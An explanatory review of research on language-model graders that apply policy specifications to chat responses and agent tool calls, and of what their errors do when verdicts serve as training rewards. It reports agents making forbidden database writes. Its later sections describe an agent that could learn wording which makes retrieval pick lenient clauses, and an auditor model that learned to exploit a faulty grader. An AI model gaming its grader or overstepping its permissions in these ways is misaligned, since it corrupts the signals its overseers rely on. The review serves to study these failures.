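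The second time, Gemini 3 Flash read what the researchers call a handling contract, a short list of what the response to that request had to provide and avoid. It caught 80 errors and agreed with people 80.5% of the time. It wrongly flagged two of the 85 correct responses with the full policies and four with the contract. With the full policies it was therefore far too lenient, as were the graders that read all 57 Model Spec rules.

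A handling contract states how the rules combine for one request before the grader sees them. Liao and colleagues want developers to do the same for a whole ruleset. But with a contract, the grader also doesn't have to find the relevant rules, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to stating how they interact. Applying a contract still takes judgment. GPT-5.5, using the same contracts, caught all 115 errors but also flagged 38 of the 85 correct responses. Liu and colleagues tested the full policies only with Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, and stronger graders might lose less without a contract.

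### Do stated ranks settle conflicts?

A specification can settle some conflicts by ranking its rules. Liao and colleagues tested this with the five authority levels of OpenAI's Model Spec. Of their 57 rules, 20 are root level, three system, one developer, 15 user and 18 guideline. In the prompt, they listed each rule with its level and explained that a rule does not apply when it conflicts with the letter or intent of a higher-level rule. The graders judged the same 500 chat exchanges as before.

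Adding the ranks reduced the inconsistency rate for Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, and made no significant difference for Olmo-3-32B. There is no obvious pattern in which graders improved, since those that improved and those that got worse both include open-weight and closed models.

Liao and colleagues also applied their measure for ranked rulesets, which ignores missed violations below a chosen level $h$. With $C_h$ for the rules at level $h$ or above, a case is inconsistent at level $h$ if

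$$Y_C(t)<\max_{c\in C_h}Y_c(t)\quad\text{or}\quad Y_C(t)>\max_{c\in C}Y_c(t)$$

The first condition holds when the grader finds a violation while judging a rule at level $h$ or above separately, but misses it when judging the whole ruleset. The second holds when the verdict on the whole ruleset is more severe than every separate verdict. At the root level, the first condition covers only the 20 rules that nothing can override, so the ranking cannot justify a missed violation. All six graders were still inconsistent in at least 20% of exchanges.

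The separate verdicts might be the wrong ones, because false alarms accumulate over separate calls. At a rate of 1.1% per rule, independent errors on the 20 root rules would produce at least one false alarm in about 20% of exchanges. Many root rules also had few real violations in these exchanges. The result therefore doesn't establish that the graders excused a genuine root-level violation in a fifth of the exchanges, but it does show that marking a rule as absolute isn't enough to make a grader treat it the same way in both settings.

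Ranks also can't settle a conflict between two rules at the same level. By the counts above, this applies to 451 of the 1,596 pairs, or 28%. The log case would be among them, because OpenAI put all the Model Spec's passages for and against asking the user at the root level.

Ranking rules also doesn't settle what each rule means. He et al. gave GPT-4 the role of an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying their orders. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 kept them shut in the elevator, even after being told that eight hours had passed, and then eight more. This followed the ranking as written, but locking people in an elevator is also a harm, so the conflict was within the top-ranked law. GPT-4 was choosing an action rather than grading one, but a grader with the same three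 laws would have to resolve the same conflict.

### When the specification conflicts with itself

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which a specification's principles conflict. They had language models write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. A chatbot can hardly follow this instruction without misleading the board.

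Three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the complete Model Spec and judged responses from five OpenAI models. The researchers were most interested in requests where all five responses failed, meaning that most of the graders called each one non-compliant or ambiguous. If five different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could have followed them. All five failed on 0.7% of requests where the models responded similarly, and on 9.7% of those where they differed most.

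Contradictory principles would explain this pattern, and Zhang and colleagues found contradictions when they read examples. But the five models come from one company and may share a fault, and the three graders may all interpret the principles too strictly, so the 9.7% isn't a count of contradictions.

The three graders often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two graders, was 0.42. All three had the same complete document, so differences in retrieval can't explain this. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles. If one grader's objection was enough to fail a response, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

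When two clauses truly contradict each other, a grader can't reach a correct verdict just by reading more carefully. The developer has to choose a convention for resolving the contradiction and give it to the grader. American law has the irreconcilability canon, which He and colleagues describe: if a legislature adopts two contradictory provisions at the same time, a court gives effect to neither. OpenAI's tie-break for root-level principles is to default to inaction. Suppose the log specification had no ranking, and its clause on questions plainly forbade the agent to ask before deleting files. Under the legal canon, neither clause would apply, so the deletion would not be a violation. Under OpenAI's tie-break, the agent should have left the 40 files alone.

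## What happens when the grader judges an agent's tool calls?

Reading more of the policy can make graders stricter when they judge tool calls, whereas Liao and colleagues found the opposite with chat responses. In one study of customer-service agents, a strong grader failed most of the correctly handled requests once it had the whole policy. The evidence on tool calls is less direct than the evidence on chat. The experiments vary how much of the policy the grader reads or how the policy is worded, or they compare the grader's verdicts with a reference. None keeps the governing clause fixed and varies only its neighbours.

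### With and without the whole policy

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested graders on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in an airline's or a shop's database. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini played the agents and produced 2,160 trajectories. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the grader passes it. The cancellation is a forbidden write, a change to the database that the agent should not have made.

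Two people labelled 120 of the trajectories. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes and judged 55 trajectories fully correct, meaning that the agent handled the request properly, complied with the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. Three graders then judged the same 120 trajectories with and without the policy document, giving one pass-or-fail verdict on each trajectory.

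| Grader | Forbidden writes caught, no policy | Forbidden writes caught, whole policy | Correct trajectories failed, no policy | Correct trajectories failed, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 4 of 55 | 3 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 55 | 40 of 55 |

The policy hardly affected the two older models, which passed nearly everything with or without it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, caught every forbidden write once it had the policy, but it also failed 73% of the correct trajectories. Random variation between runs can't explain that jump, because Sol judged each trajectory twice in each condition and its two verdicts differed in only 11 of 240 cases.

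The policy mostly made Sol stricter. A grader that fails nearly every trajectory would also catch all 11 forbidden writes, so a fairer measure subtracts the share of correct trajectories that the grader failed from the share of forbidden writes that it caught. For Sol, this difference was 25 percentage points without the policy and 27 with it, so it separated the two groups about equally well. The labels also include 42 other trajectories with a wrong decision about the database, such as a missing or incorrect change. Across all 53 wrong decisions, the difference fell from 44 points without the policy to 23 with it.

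This experiment compares no policy with a whole policy, rather than one clause with that clause plus its neighbours. Without the policy, the grader had to judge by its own standard of good customer service. With it, the grader received the governing clause and every neighbouring clause at once. Sol may have caught the six extra forbidden writes simply because it now had the rule that forbade them. The 29 extra rejections of correct trajectories might come from neighbouring clauses that Sol misapplied, or from a governing clause that it applied too strictly. Im does not report Sol's reasons for these rejections.

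### How much the human labels settle

The labels are least certain on policy compliance. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, first agreed on compliance in 65% of the trajectories, with a kappa of 0.32. They then met to settle the criteria and labelled compliance again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed low, at 0.31, partly because both now called most trajectories compliant. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. They resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion.

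The criterion the annotators settled on also affects how to interpret Sol's rejections. They counted a trajectory as compliant if the final situation complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Suppose an agent changes a booking before the customer has confirmed, and the customer then says that the change is what they wanted. The annotators could count that as compliant, whereas a grader reading the policy line by line would find a breach. Some of the 40 rejections may therefore be correct under the text of the policy.

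Sol's verdicts with the policy matched the human compliance labels only 46% of the time, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 trajectories. Calling every trajectory compliant would have matched them 69% of the time. The result shows that Sol applied a much stricter standard than the annotators had agreed on. It isn't conclusive about how well Sol read the policy, because two people often disagreed about compliance.

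### Rejections over procedure

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined a grader's reasons for such rejections. Four graders judged 1,240 conversations from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in half of them and GPT-4o in the other half. The graders read the policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results. Li checked their verdicts against the benchmark's own reward, which depends on the final state of the database.

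GPT-6 Sol (a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol) rejected 79% of the conversations that the reward counted as successful and accepted 7% of the failed ones. GPT-5 mini, given the same policy, showed nearly the opposite pattern and accepted 57% of the failed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were in between, with error rates of 25% to 42% in each direction.

Under one clause of the policy, an agent should not call a tool and message the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, averaging 7.4 such turns in its successful retail conversations. GPT-4o did it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, averaging 0.5 such turns across them all. The reward doesn't check for this, but GPT-6 Sol cited the clause in 31.7% (about 111) of its 350 rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

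The success rates imply that Claude had about 391 successful conversations, so GPT-6 Sol rejected 90% of them, compared with 68% of GPT-4o's. If GPT-6 Sol had accepted every conversation it rejected citing this clause, its rejection rate for Claude would have been about 61%. The clause could therefore explain the whole gap between the two agents, but not most of the rejections. Other clauses, or a generally strict reading of the policy, must have caused the rest.

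The grader also doesn't seem to have applied the clause evenly. None of its 236 rejections of GPT-4o's successful conversations cited the clause, though many of those conversations probably breached it. GPT-6 Sol may have missed a breach that occurred only once, or it may have cited a different fault it rated as worse. Li classified the reasons by keyword and did not check that each one matched what happened in the conversation.

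A developer choosing between the two agents would pick a different one depending on which measure they used. On retail tasks, Claude did 9 points better than GPT-4o according to the reward, but GPT-4o did 17.8 points better according to GPT-6 Sol, with an uncertainty interval of 11.8 to 24.1 points, which excludes a tie.

GPT-6 Sol may have been right to reject these conversations. The clause was part of the policy, and the prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy. A correct rejection over this clause isn't interference as defined in the first section, because the clause applies and the agent broke it. The problem is that the grader gives one verdict on the whole trajectory, so "violation" can be correct even when the agent handled the main request properly, as with the file-size clause in the log case.

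Li did not run the graders without the policy or without this clause, so the experiment can't show how many verdicts the clause changed. A conversation that GPT-6 Sol rejected because of the combined turns might still have failed for another reason without the clause.

### A grader and a program with the same clauses

*NOMOS* compared an AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a hand-written program that checks policy clauses. They were compared on 160 tool calls from tau2-bench that each changed the database, 60 of which the program had marked as violations. The grader judged every call twice, once with the full policy and once with only the clauses that the program covered. It read the whole conversation up to the call but didn't see the program's rules or verdicts.

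With the matching clauses, the grader agreed with the program on 51.6% of calls and had a kappa of 0.02, which is almost exactly chance. The researchers then used the recorded tool results to settle the disputed facts where they could. Of the 77 disagreements:

- 30 were the grader's mistakes about facts. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window.
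- 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause. In 24 of these, the program required a fresh "yes" for each change, while the grader accepted one "yes" for several changes that the agent had announced together. In the other 19, the grader wanted the agent to list the details before asking, which the program couldn't check.
- 3 were violations that the program had missed, and the researchers could not resolve the last one.

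The grader and the program disagreed about confirmation in both directions. The grader was more lenient than the program about how many confirmations an agent needed, but stricter about how the agent had to ask. In the log case, the first issue is whether the agent can ask once for all 40 files or must ask 40 separate questions. The second is whether it can simply ask "Shall I go ahead?" or must list the files first. The invented clause doesn't specify either.

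In six of the grader's mistakes, a neighbouring clause seems more likely to have affected the verdict. The agent had miscalculated a baggage charge, and the grader cleared the call on grounds of confirmation, apparently treating the customer's agreement as enough. This resembles the log example, in which a grader clears the deletion because no security incident is open. But the grader never judged these calls with the baggage clause alone, and it may just have missed the wrong amount.

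With the full policy, agreement was almost the same, at 50.0%, but the neighbouring clauses it adds may still have changed individual verdicts. Some of those clauses do apply, and they led to the 14 extra flags mentioned in the first section. If the grader had cleared all 14 calls when it had fewer clauses, the other disagreements must have fallen from 77 to about 66, so around 11 verdicts moved towards the program's. The totals would then be similar despite changes in both directions, which could be improvements, interference or jitter.

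### Moving an exception and adding a version number

Weng and colleagues had better control over what changed, because they edited one policy and kept its meaning the same. The policy had six criteria, such as not sharing user data without authorisation, and the graders judged whole agent trajectories as safe or unsafe.

One edit moved exceptions from the middle of a clause to the start. It changed "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" to say first that sharing with verified authorisation is acceptable, then that sharing without it is a violation. Retrieval can produce the same order by accident. In the log example, the exception about retention settings had a higher similarity score than the confirmation clause, so the grader would read the exception before the rule. Unlike the edit, retrieval can also disconnect an exception from the rule it modifies.

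In a separate test, the researchers added metadata irrelevant to any verdict, such as a version number, a review date and an evaluator's ID. The table shows the results of both edits, but they can't be compared directly because the exception column gives flips above jitter and the metadata column gives raw flips.

| Grader | Jitter | Exception moved to the front: flips above jitter | Metadata added: all flips | Metadata flips to "unsafe" and to "safe" |
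|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 10.5% | 16 and 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 7 and 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 9 and 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 2.5% | 3 and 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

Moving the exception flipped significantly more verdicts than jitter did for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek showed the largest effect, 9.1%, though the 95% interval is wide (3.2% to 14.6%). The graders ranked differently on a second policy, where GPT-5.4-mini's excess over jitter rose to 6.4% and Claude Haiku's fell to 1.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader stable on one policy will be stable on another.

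Moving exceptions flipped verdicts in both directions. In one trajectory, an agent republished public-health material from a website. DeepSeek called this safe in all three runs under the original policy. When the authorisation exception came first, it called the same action unsafe because the agent had not verified authorisation, although the material was public. In another trajectory, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The grader mistakenly called this unsafe under the original policy, but corrected its verdict to safe after the exception moved.

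The metadata results lean towards strictness, with 35 verdicts across the four graders changing to "unsafe" and 8 to "safe". Weng and colleagues suggest that version numbers and audit notes make a policy seem more formal and so more demanding. The effect may be small, because the figures include jitter. DeepSeek's raw flip rate was no higher than its jitter, so the only sign that the metadata affected its verdicts is that they changed mostly in one direction.

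The metadata contains no rule that a grader could misapply, so it is close to the neutral-text control that the chat tests with unrelated rules lacked. If a version number can push a verdict towards "unsafe", some of the effect of an irrelevant clause may be unrelated to the clause's content.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess flips under any of the equivalent rewrites. It did respond to a change in meaning, as replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 59% of its verdicts, all from "unsafe" to "safe". The researchers still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. This seems too harsh, because about 40% of the comparisons in its test were of this kind, so random flips would have produced a larger share. Its excess flip rate also suggests that most of these flips were jitter.

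The grader that became so strict when given the airline and retail policies was also the most stable of these five when a policy's wording changed. These results are compatible because a grader can apply a strict reading consistently. The first result compares having a policy with having none, while the second compares two versions of the same policy.

### Why stricter here and more lenient in chat?

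Much of the apparent contradiction with the chat studies comes from their baselines. Let $q_0$ be the share of cases that a grader flags with no clauses in its prompt, $q_1$ the share with only the governing clause, and $q_n$ the share with many clauses. Liao and colleagues compared many rules with one and found $q_n<q_1$. For Sol, Im compared a whole policy with none and found $q_n>q_0$. Both can be true of the same grader if

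$$q_0<q_n<q_1$$

In the log case, a grader with no clauses might pass the deletion because the user asked for a clean-up. With only the confirmation clause, the grader would probably flag it. With the whole specification, the grader might flag it less often than with that one clause but more often than with none. Im didn't test a grader given only one clause, so nobody knows whether Sol behaves like this.

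The graders were also answering different questions. The leniency that Liao and colleagues found was mostly in verdicts on individual rules, whereas the graders of customer-service agents gave one verdict on each trajectory, which can fail over any clause. A grader can become more lenient on every clause and still fail more trajectories. Suppose that it wrongly flags a clause 10% of the time when it sees only that clause, but 8% of the time when it sees 16 clauses together. If the errors are independent, the share of correct trajectories with at least one false alarm is

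$$1-0.92^{16}\approx 74\%$$

Sol failed about the same share of correct trajectories. The example shows that a grader can be lenient on each clause and still reject a large share of whole trajectories. The error rates are invented, so the match doesn't show that Sol's mistakes arose this way.

The wording of the question can affect the verdict even when the model and policy stay the same. Im also used GPT-4.1-mini as a gate, which had to check the evidence against the policy before the agent changed anything in the database. The model passed nearly everything when it graded finished conversations, but as a gate it rejected one legitimate order change five times. Software had shortened the record and cut off the order's status, so the model could not confirm that the order was still pending. The shortened record was a large part of the problem, but a model asked to verify every condition will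 also treat missing evidence as a reason to reject. It may fail to detect the same gap when asked whether a conversation went well.

Policies for agents also contain more procedural clauses, and a long trajectory gives an agent many chances to break them. Claude broke the rule on combined turns about seven times in a typical successful retail conversation. A grader looking for such a breach has little to weigh up, because it only has to check whether the turn contains both a message and a tool call. Many of the 57 chat rules are matters of degree, such as "Be warm", which gives a grader more room to excuse a response. The references used for tool calls also make the grader look stricter, since a final database state can be correct after any number of procedural breaches.

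Not all graders that judge tool calls are strict. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 mini were lenient even with the whole policy. In chat, GPT-5.5 was too strict when it applied the handling contracts that Liu and colleagues tested. Which grader is used seems to matter at least as much as the kind of behaviour it judges.

The same grader can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. In another part of the study, Li had GPT-6 Sol judge whether software patches by 35 coding agents fixed the reported problem. It had only the problem description and the patch, with no policy to apply. For the median agent, it accepted 40% of the failed patches and rejected 22% of the successful ones. On the customer-service conversations, the corresponding figures were 7% and 79%. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to the policy.

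### The missing comparison

None of these four studies compares a grader's verdicts given the governing clause alone with its verdicts given that clause and retrieved neighbours, on agent actions whose correct verdicts are known. Im's study includes human labels but no single-clause condition. *NOMOS* compares two sets of clauses, but both are large and the extra clauses sometimes apply. Weng and colleagues keep the correct verdict fixed but change a policy's wording and layout rather than the clauses that accompany a rule.

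The trajectories and labels from Im are public and would be a reasonable starting point. A researcher could identify the governing clause for each trajectory and ask for a verdict on that clause with only the clauses it depends on, with retrieved neighbours added, and with neutral text of the same length in place of the neighbours. A fourth condition with no clauses would allow comparison with the existing results. People would have to label the trajectories again, because the current labels cover compliance with the whole policy. They might agree more often about one clause than they did about the whole policy.

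The 120 trajectories would be enough to detect only a fairly large effect. With Sol's jitter of 6.3%, the sample-size formula that Weng and colleagues use gives about 60 trajectories for an 80% chance of detecting ten percentage points of excess flips, and about 220 for five points.

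## What does a shifted verdict teach the agent in training?

Developers also use graders' verdicts as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If neighbouring clauses flip a verdict, training may reward something the specification forbids. In theory, random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas repeated errors on one clause can teach a model to break it. One 2026 experiment shows a model exploiting a faulty grader, but that grader read one clause at a time. Nobody appears to have compared the same agent trained with and without neighbouring clauses in the grader's prompt.

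### Deliberative alignment, step by step

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains reasoning models on the text of safety policies. Its published tests concern chat responses. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each training conversation, it puts the relevant specification text in the system prompt.
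2. A model writes a response, including reasoning that refers to this text.
3. A reward model that can see the policies scores the responses, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in its prompt.
5. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's new responses, again with access to the policies.

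OpenAI sorts the prompts by safety category and tailors the text to each category, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it shortens the text. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which adapts the method for open models, wrote a separate specification for each kind of hazard because a full-length one might impair weaker models' reasoning. It also left out general rules, such as the aim of benefiting humanity. Selection by category is coarser than top-$k$ retrieval but can fail in the same way. For example, the text on violent crime could omit an exception that the developer had filed under another category.

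Neighbouring clauses could affect most of these steps. The model that writes the responses reads the selected clauses together, so it may trade one off against another, as some graders seemed to do with the 57 Model Spec rules. If the reward model makes the same trade-off, the response passes the filter. Deleting the specification text then removes the only record of which clauses were present. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to correct the error, because the same reward model scores the new responses.

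OpenAI's announcement includes no test for any of this. The method worked overall, since o1 resisted attempts to bypass its safety rules better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But a better average could still hide one weakened clause.

Choosing clauses is harder when the grader is judging an agent. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling side effects, and in the log case those two aims conflict. In 2026, Anthropic used a version of deliberative alignment's fine-tuning stage as a baseline in experiments on agents that have to accept their own replacement. That baseline was trained on single-turn conversations, so it doesn't show how well a grader would reward long trajectories of tool calls.

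### Scoring separate propositions

Another method from OpenAI keeps the judgements apart. Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), split a policy for chat responses into yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions. One is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user's request. A grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the reward is

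$$R=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a separate model of helpfulness and $w_i$ is a learned weight. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial responses whose correct ranking they knew. For a forbidden request, a polite refusal had to score above a judgmental one, and both had to score above a response that complied.

The developer, not the grader, therefore decides how the rules combine. The category of the request determines which ranking applies, so a statement of refusal counts in favour of a response to a forbidden request and against a response to a harmless one.

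Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when answering one specific question than when rating a response against a large policy, though they give no figures for that comparison. Accuracy on single propositions also depended heavily on the grader, ranging from 43.8% for their smallest model to 93.6% for their largest. The propositions were not completely isolated, since the prompts also described the content and behaviour policies.

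How much one wrong verdict changes the reward depends on how the system combines verdicts. In the reward that *MetaRubric* (2026) analyses, a wrong verdict changes the total in proportion to the criterion's weight. Suppose the log specification gives the confirmation clause a weight of 9 and the clause on file sizes a weight of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, wrongly approving the deletion adds 0.9, and wrongly objecting to the units subtracts 0.1. With a single pass-or-fail verdict, either mistake can change the reward by a full point.

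Grading each criterion in a separate call greatly increases the number of calls in training. The medical conversations in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* had 11.5 criteria on average, so grading eight attempts this way would take 92 calls instead of eight. Some training systems already put several criteria in one call. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gets a single score from one reading of the whole rubric. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B to judge chat responses on up to four criteria at a time.

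In the rubric-interference tests on medical conversations, reading a few rules together led the same model to change roughly one in seven of the verdicts it gave when it read each rule alone, so some training rewards could already contain errors at about that rate. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* can't show how such errors affect the trained model, because it compares ways of combining the scores and uses the same grader calls for each.

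### How much the errors shrink the reward

Suppose a passing attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failing one earns 0. Let $p$ be the false-pass rate, the probability that the grader passes a violation, and $q$ the false-fail rate, the probability that it fails compliant behaviour. Compliant behaviour then earns $1-q$ on average and a violation earns $p$, so the expected reward gap is

$$J=(1-q)-p=1-p-q$$

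A perfect grader has a gap of 1. At 0, complying earns no more than violating, and below 0, violating pays better.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap does under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

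Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If $b$ is the share of attempts that violate the rule and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

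The sign of $J$ alone determines whether violations become more or less common during training. They eventually disappear if $J$ is positive, with errors affecting only how long that takes, and they replace compliant behaviour if $J$ is negative. The formula gives no change when $b=1$, so an agent that never asks before deleting can't learn to ask, however good the grader is.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

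The verdicts on customer-service agents that Im collected give a rough idea of the gap for tool calls:

| Grader | Wrong database decisions passed | Correct trajectories failed | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 47 of 53 | 1 of 55 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, whole policy | 46 of 53 | 0 of 55 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 39 of 53 | 4 of 55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, whole policy | 43 of 53 | 3 of 55 | 0.13 |
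| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 19 of 53 | 11 of 55 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole policy | 2 of 53 | 40 of 55 | 0.23 |

With the policy, Sol's strictness nearly halved its gap, as the previous section showed. Lenient graders err in the opposite direction and have an even smaller gap. These figures exclude 12 trajectories in which the database decision was right but something else was wrong, and they don't isolate the effect of neighbouring clauses.

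All six gaps are positive, so according to the theory an agent would still learn to comply. Late in training, the number of steps needed to reach a given low rate of violations is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}/J$. At Sol's error rates, training would take about twice as long with the policy as without it.

A strict grader can also fail every attempt in a group. Every advantage is then zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. Suppose that four of eight attempts are compliant and that the grader's errors are independent. At Sol's error rates with the policy, the grader would fail all eight attempts in about 24% of groups. Without the policy, it would do so in fewer than 1%.

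The same strictness can be useful in a filter like the one in deliberative alignment. If 20% of responses are violations, a filter with the error rates Sol had without the policy would keep 71% of the responses, and 10% of those would be violations. With the error rates Sol had with the policy, the filter would keep 23% of the responses, but 3% of those would be violations. A developer with plenty of data might prefer the strict filter, provided it doesn't discard nearly all the examples of some legitimate behaviour.

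### Errors tied to one clause

The theory assumes that the grader is equally likely to pass a violation of any clause. This assumption probably doesn't hold for interference, because a neighbouring clause affects only the cases in which retrieval selects it.

Imagine an agent that trains equally on ten kinds of task. On nine of them, the grader passes 10% of violations and fails 20% of compliant attempts, which is a gap of 0.7. The tenth is deleting logs. There, the clause on security incidents leads the grader to pass 90% of deletions made without asking, while it still fails 20% of the attempts that asked first. The gap on that task is

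$$1-0.9-0.2=-0.1$$

An average of 0.62 over all ten tasks would teach the agent to comply everywhere if the errors were spread evenly. But they are concentrated in the log task, where deleting without asking earns more reward than asking. More attempts don't average the error out, because it recurs every time. The agent might still learn to ask before deleting logs by carrying over the habit from the other nine tasks.

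Software tests that reward models for writing code can have similarly uneven errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the tests were too lenient but still distinguished correct code from incorrect code on average. Close to half of the reward they gave wrongly went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance. Even so, performance on unseen tasks stayed within the margin the researchers had set beforehand. Concentrated errors don't necessarily do measurable damage, but they don't show up in an average error rate.

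A rejection that cites one clause can be correct. In one of the retail conversations that Li examined, the agent identified the right order, obtained the customer's agreement and submitted the exchange. GPT-6 Sol failed the agent because it did not remind the customer to confirm that they had listed every item, as the policy requires. Used as a reward, this verdict would teach the agent to give the reminder. But an agent that exchanged the wrong item would also get zero. GPT-6 Sol's gap, measured against the benchmark's own reward, was only 0.14, so its verdicts would give an agent little reason to complete the exchange correctly.

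### When attempts face different clauses

GRPO's comparison is fair only if the grader applies the same standard to every attempt in a group. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, the criteria depend only on the task, so they are the same for every attempt at it. But a retriever that builds its query from the trajectory can return different clauses for each attempt.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the log task and deletes the files without asking every time. All four should fail. In three, retrieval finds the confirmation clause and the grader returns "violation". In the fourth, the agent's closing message is mostly about the disk space it freed, so retrieval selects a clause about storage instead, and the grader passes the attempt. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives advantages of about −0.58 for the first three attempts and +1.73 for the fourth. Training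 then reinforces the fourth attempt, even though it differs from the others only in how the agent described the deletion.

If all four attempts had the same clauses and got the same verdict, every advantage would be zero, even if the verdict was wrong. Subtracting the group's mean removes an error only if all the attempts share it.

Over many groups, an agent could learn to write closing messages that lead the retrieval system to return lenient clauses. The agent wouldn't need to understand how retrieval works, because training reinforces whatever wording tends to precede a pass. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

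One precaution would be to choose the clauses from the user's request alone. But a request like "clean up old logs" doesn't show whether the agent will delete files in a shared folder or email a colleague, so this could miss clauses that matter. Another precaution would be to pool the clauses retrieved for all the attempts in a group and judge each attempt against the whole pool. That would keep the standard constant within the group, but the prompt would be longer and contain more neighbouring clauses. Pooling also wouldn't correct a grader that favours violations under the shared clauses, as in the example of the security-incident clause.

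### A model that learned to exploit its grader

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor, a small model that plays a customer and tries to get a flight-booking agent to break its policies. They left the agent unchanged. Programs checked 16 of the 20 policies. A language model grader checked the other four during training and contributed to the auditor's reward. One of those four, much like the confirmation clause in the log case, required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing anything.

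The grader saw one policy at a time, together with the relevant part of the conversation and evidence from the agent's tools, so interference from neighbouring clauses didn't cause its mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed about only one. The grader matched their verdict in 39.6% of the other 207, with a kappa of 0.084, barely better than chance. It missed four of the 42 real violations and wrongly reported a violation in 121 of the 165 cases that had none.

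The auditor earned its reward for finding violations, so a false alarm was a false pass from its point of view. These counts give a reward gap of

$$1-\frac{121}{165}-\frac{4}{42}\approx 0.17$$

The overall gap is positive, but the result for the confirmation clause was much worse than average. Every violation of that clause that the grader reported in the labelled cases was false.

During GRPO training, the number of times the grader reported a breach of this clause rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked for changes made without prior confirmation found none. Few were possible, because the agent made only nine holds and bookings in the final 50-episode test of a GRPO-trained auditor. The auditor had become better at producing conversations that the grader misread. A simple repeatability check wouldn't have exposed the problem, since repeated calls to the grader agreed on more than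 90% of labels.

The damage was limited. When Mishra and colleagues rescored the results with programs for all 20 policies, the best auditors had exposed violations of 11 policies instead of 12, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. Another training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), produced no similar rise in false reports. It learns only from the best and worst attempts in a group and ignores how much they differ, which may have made it less sensitive to this error.

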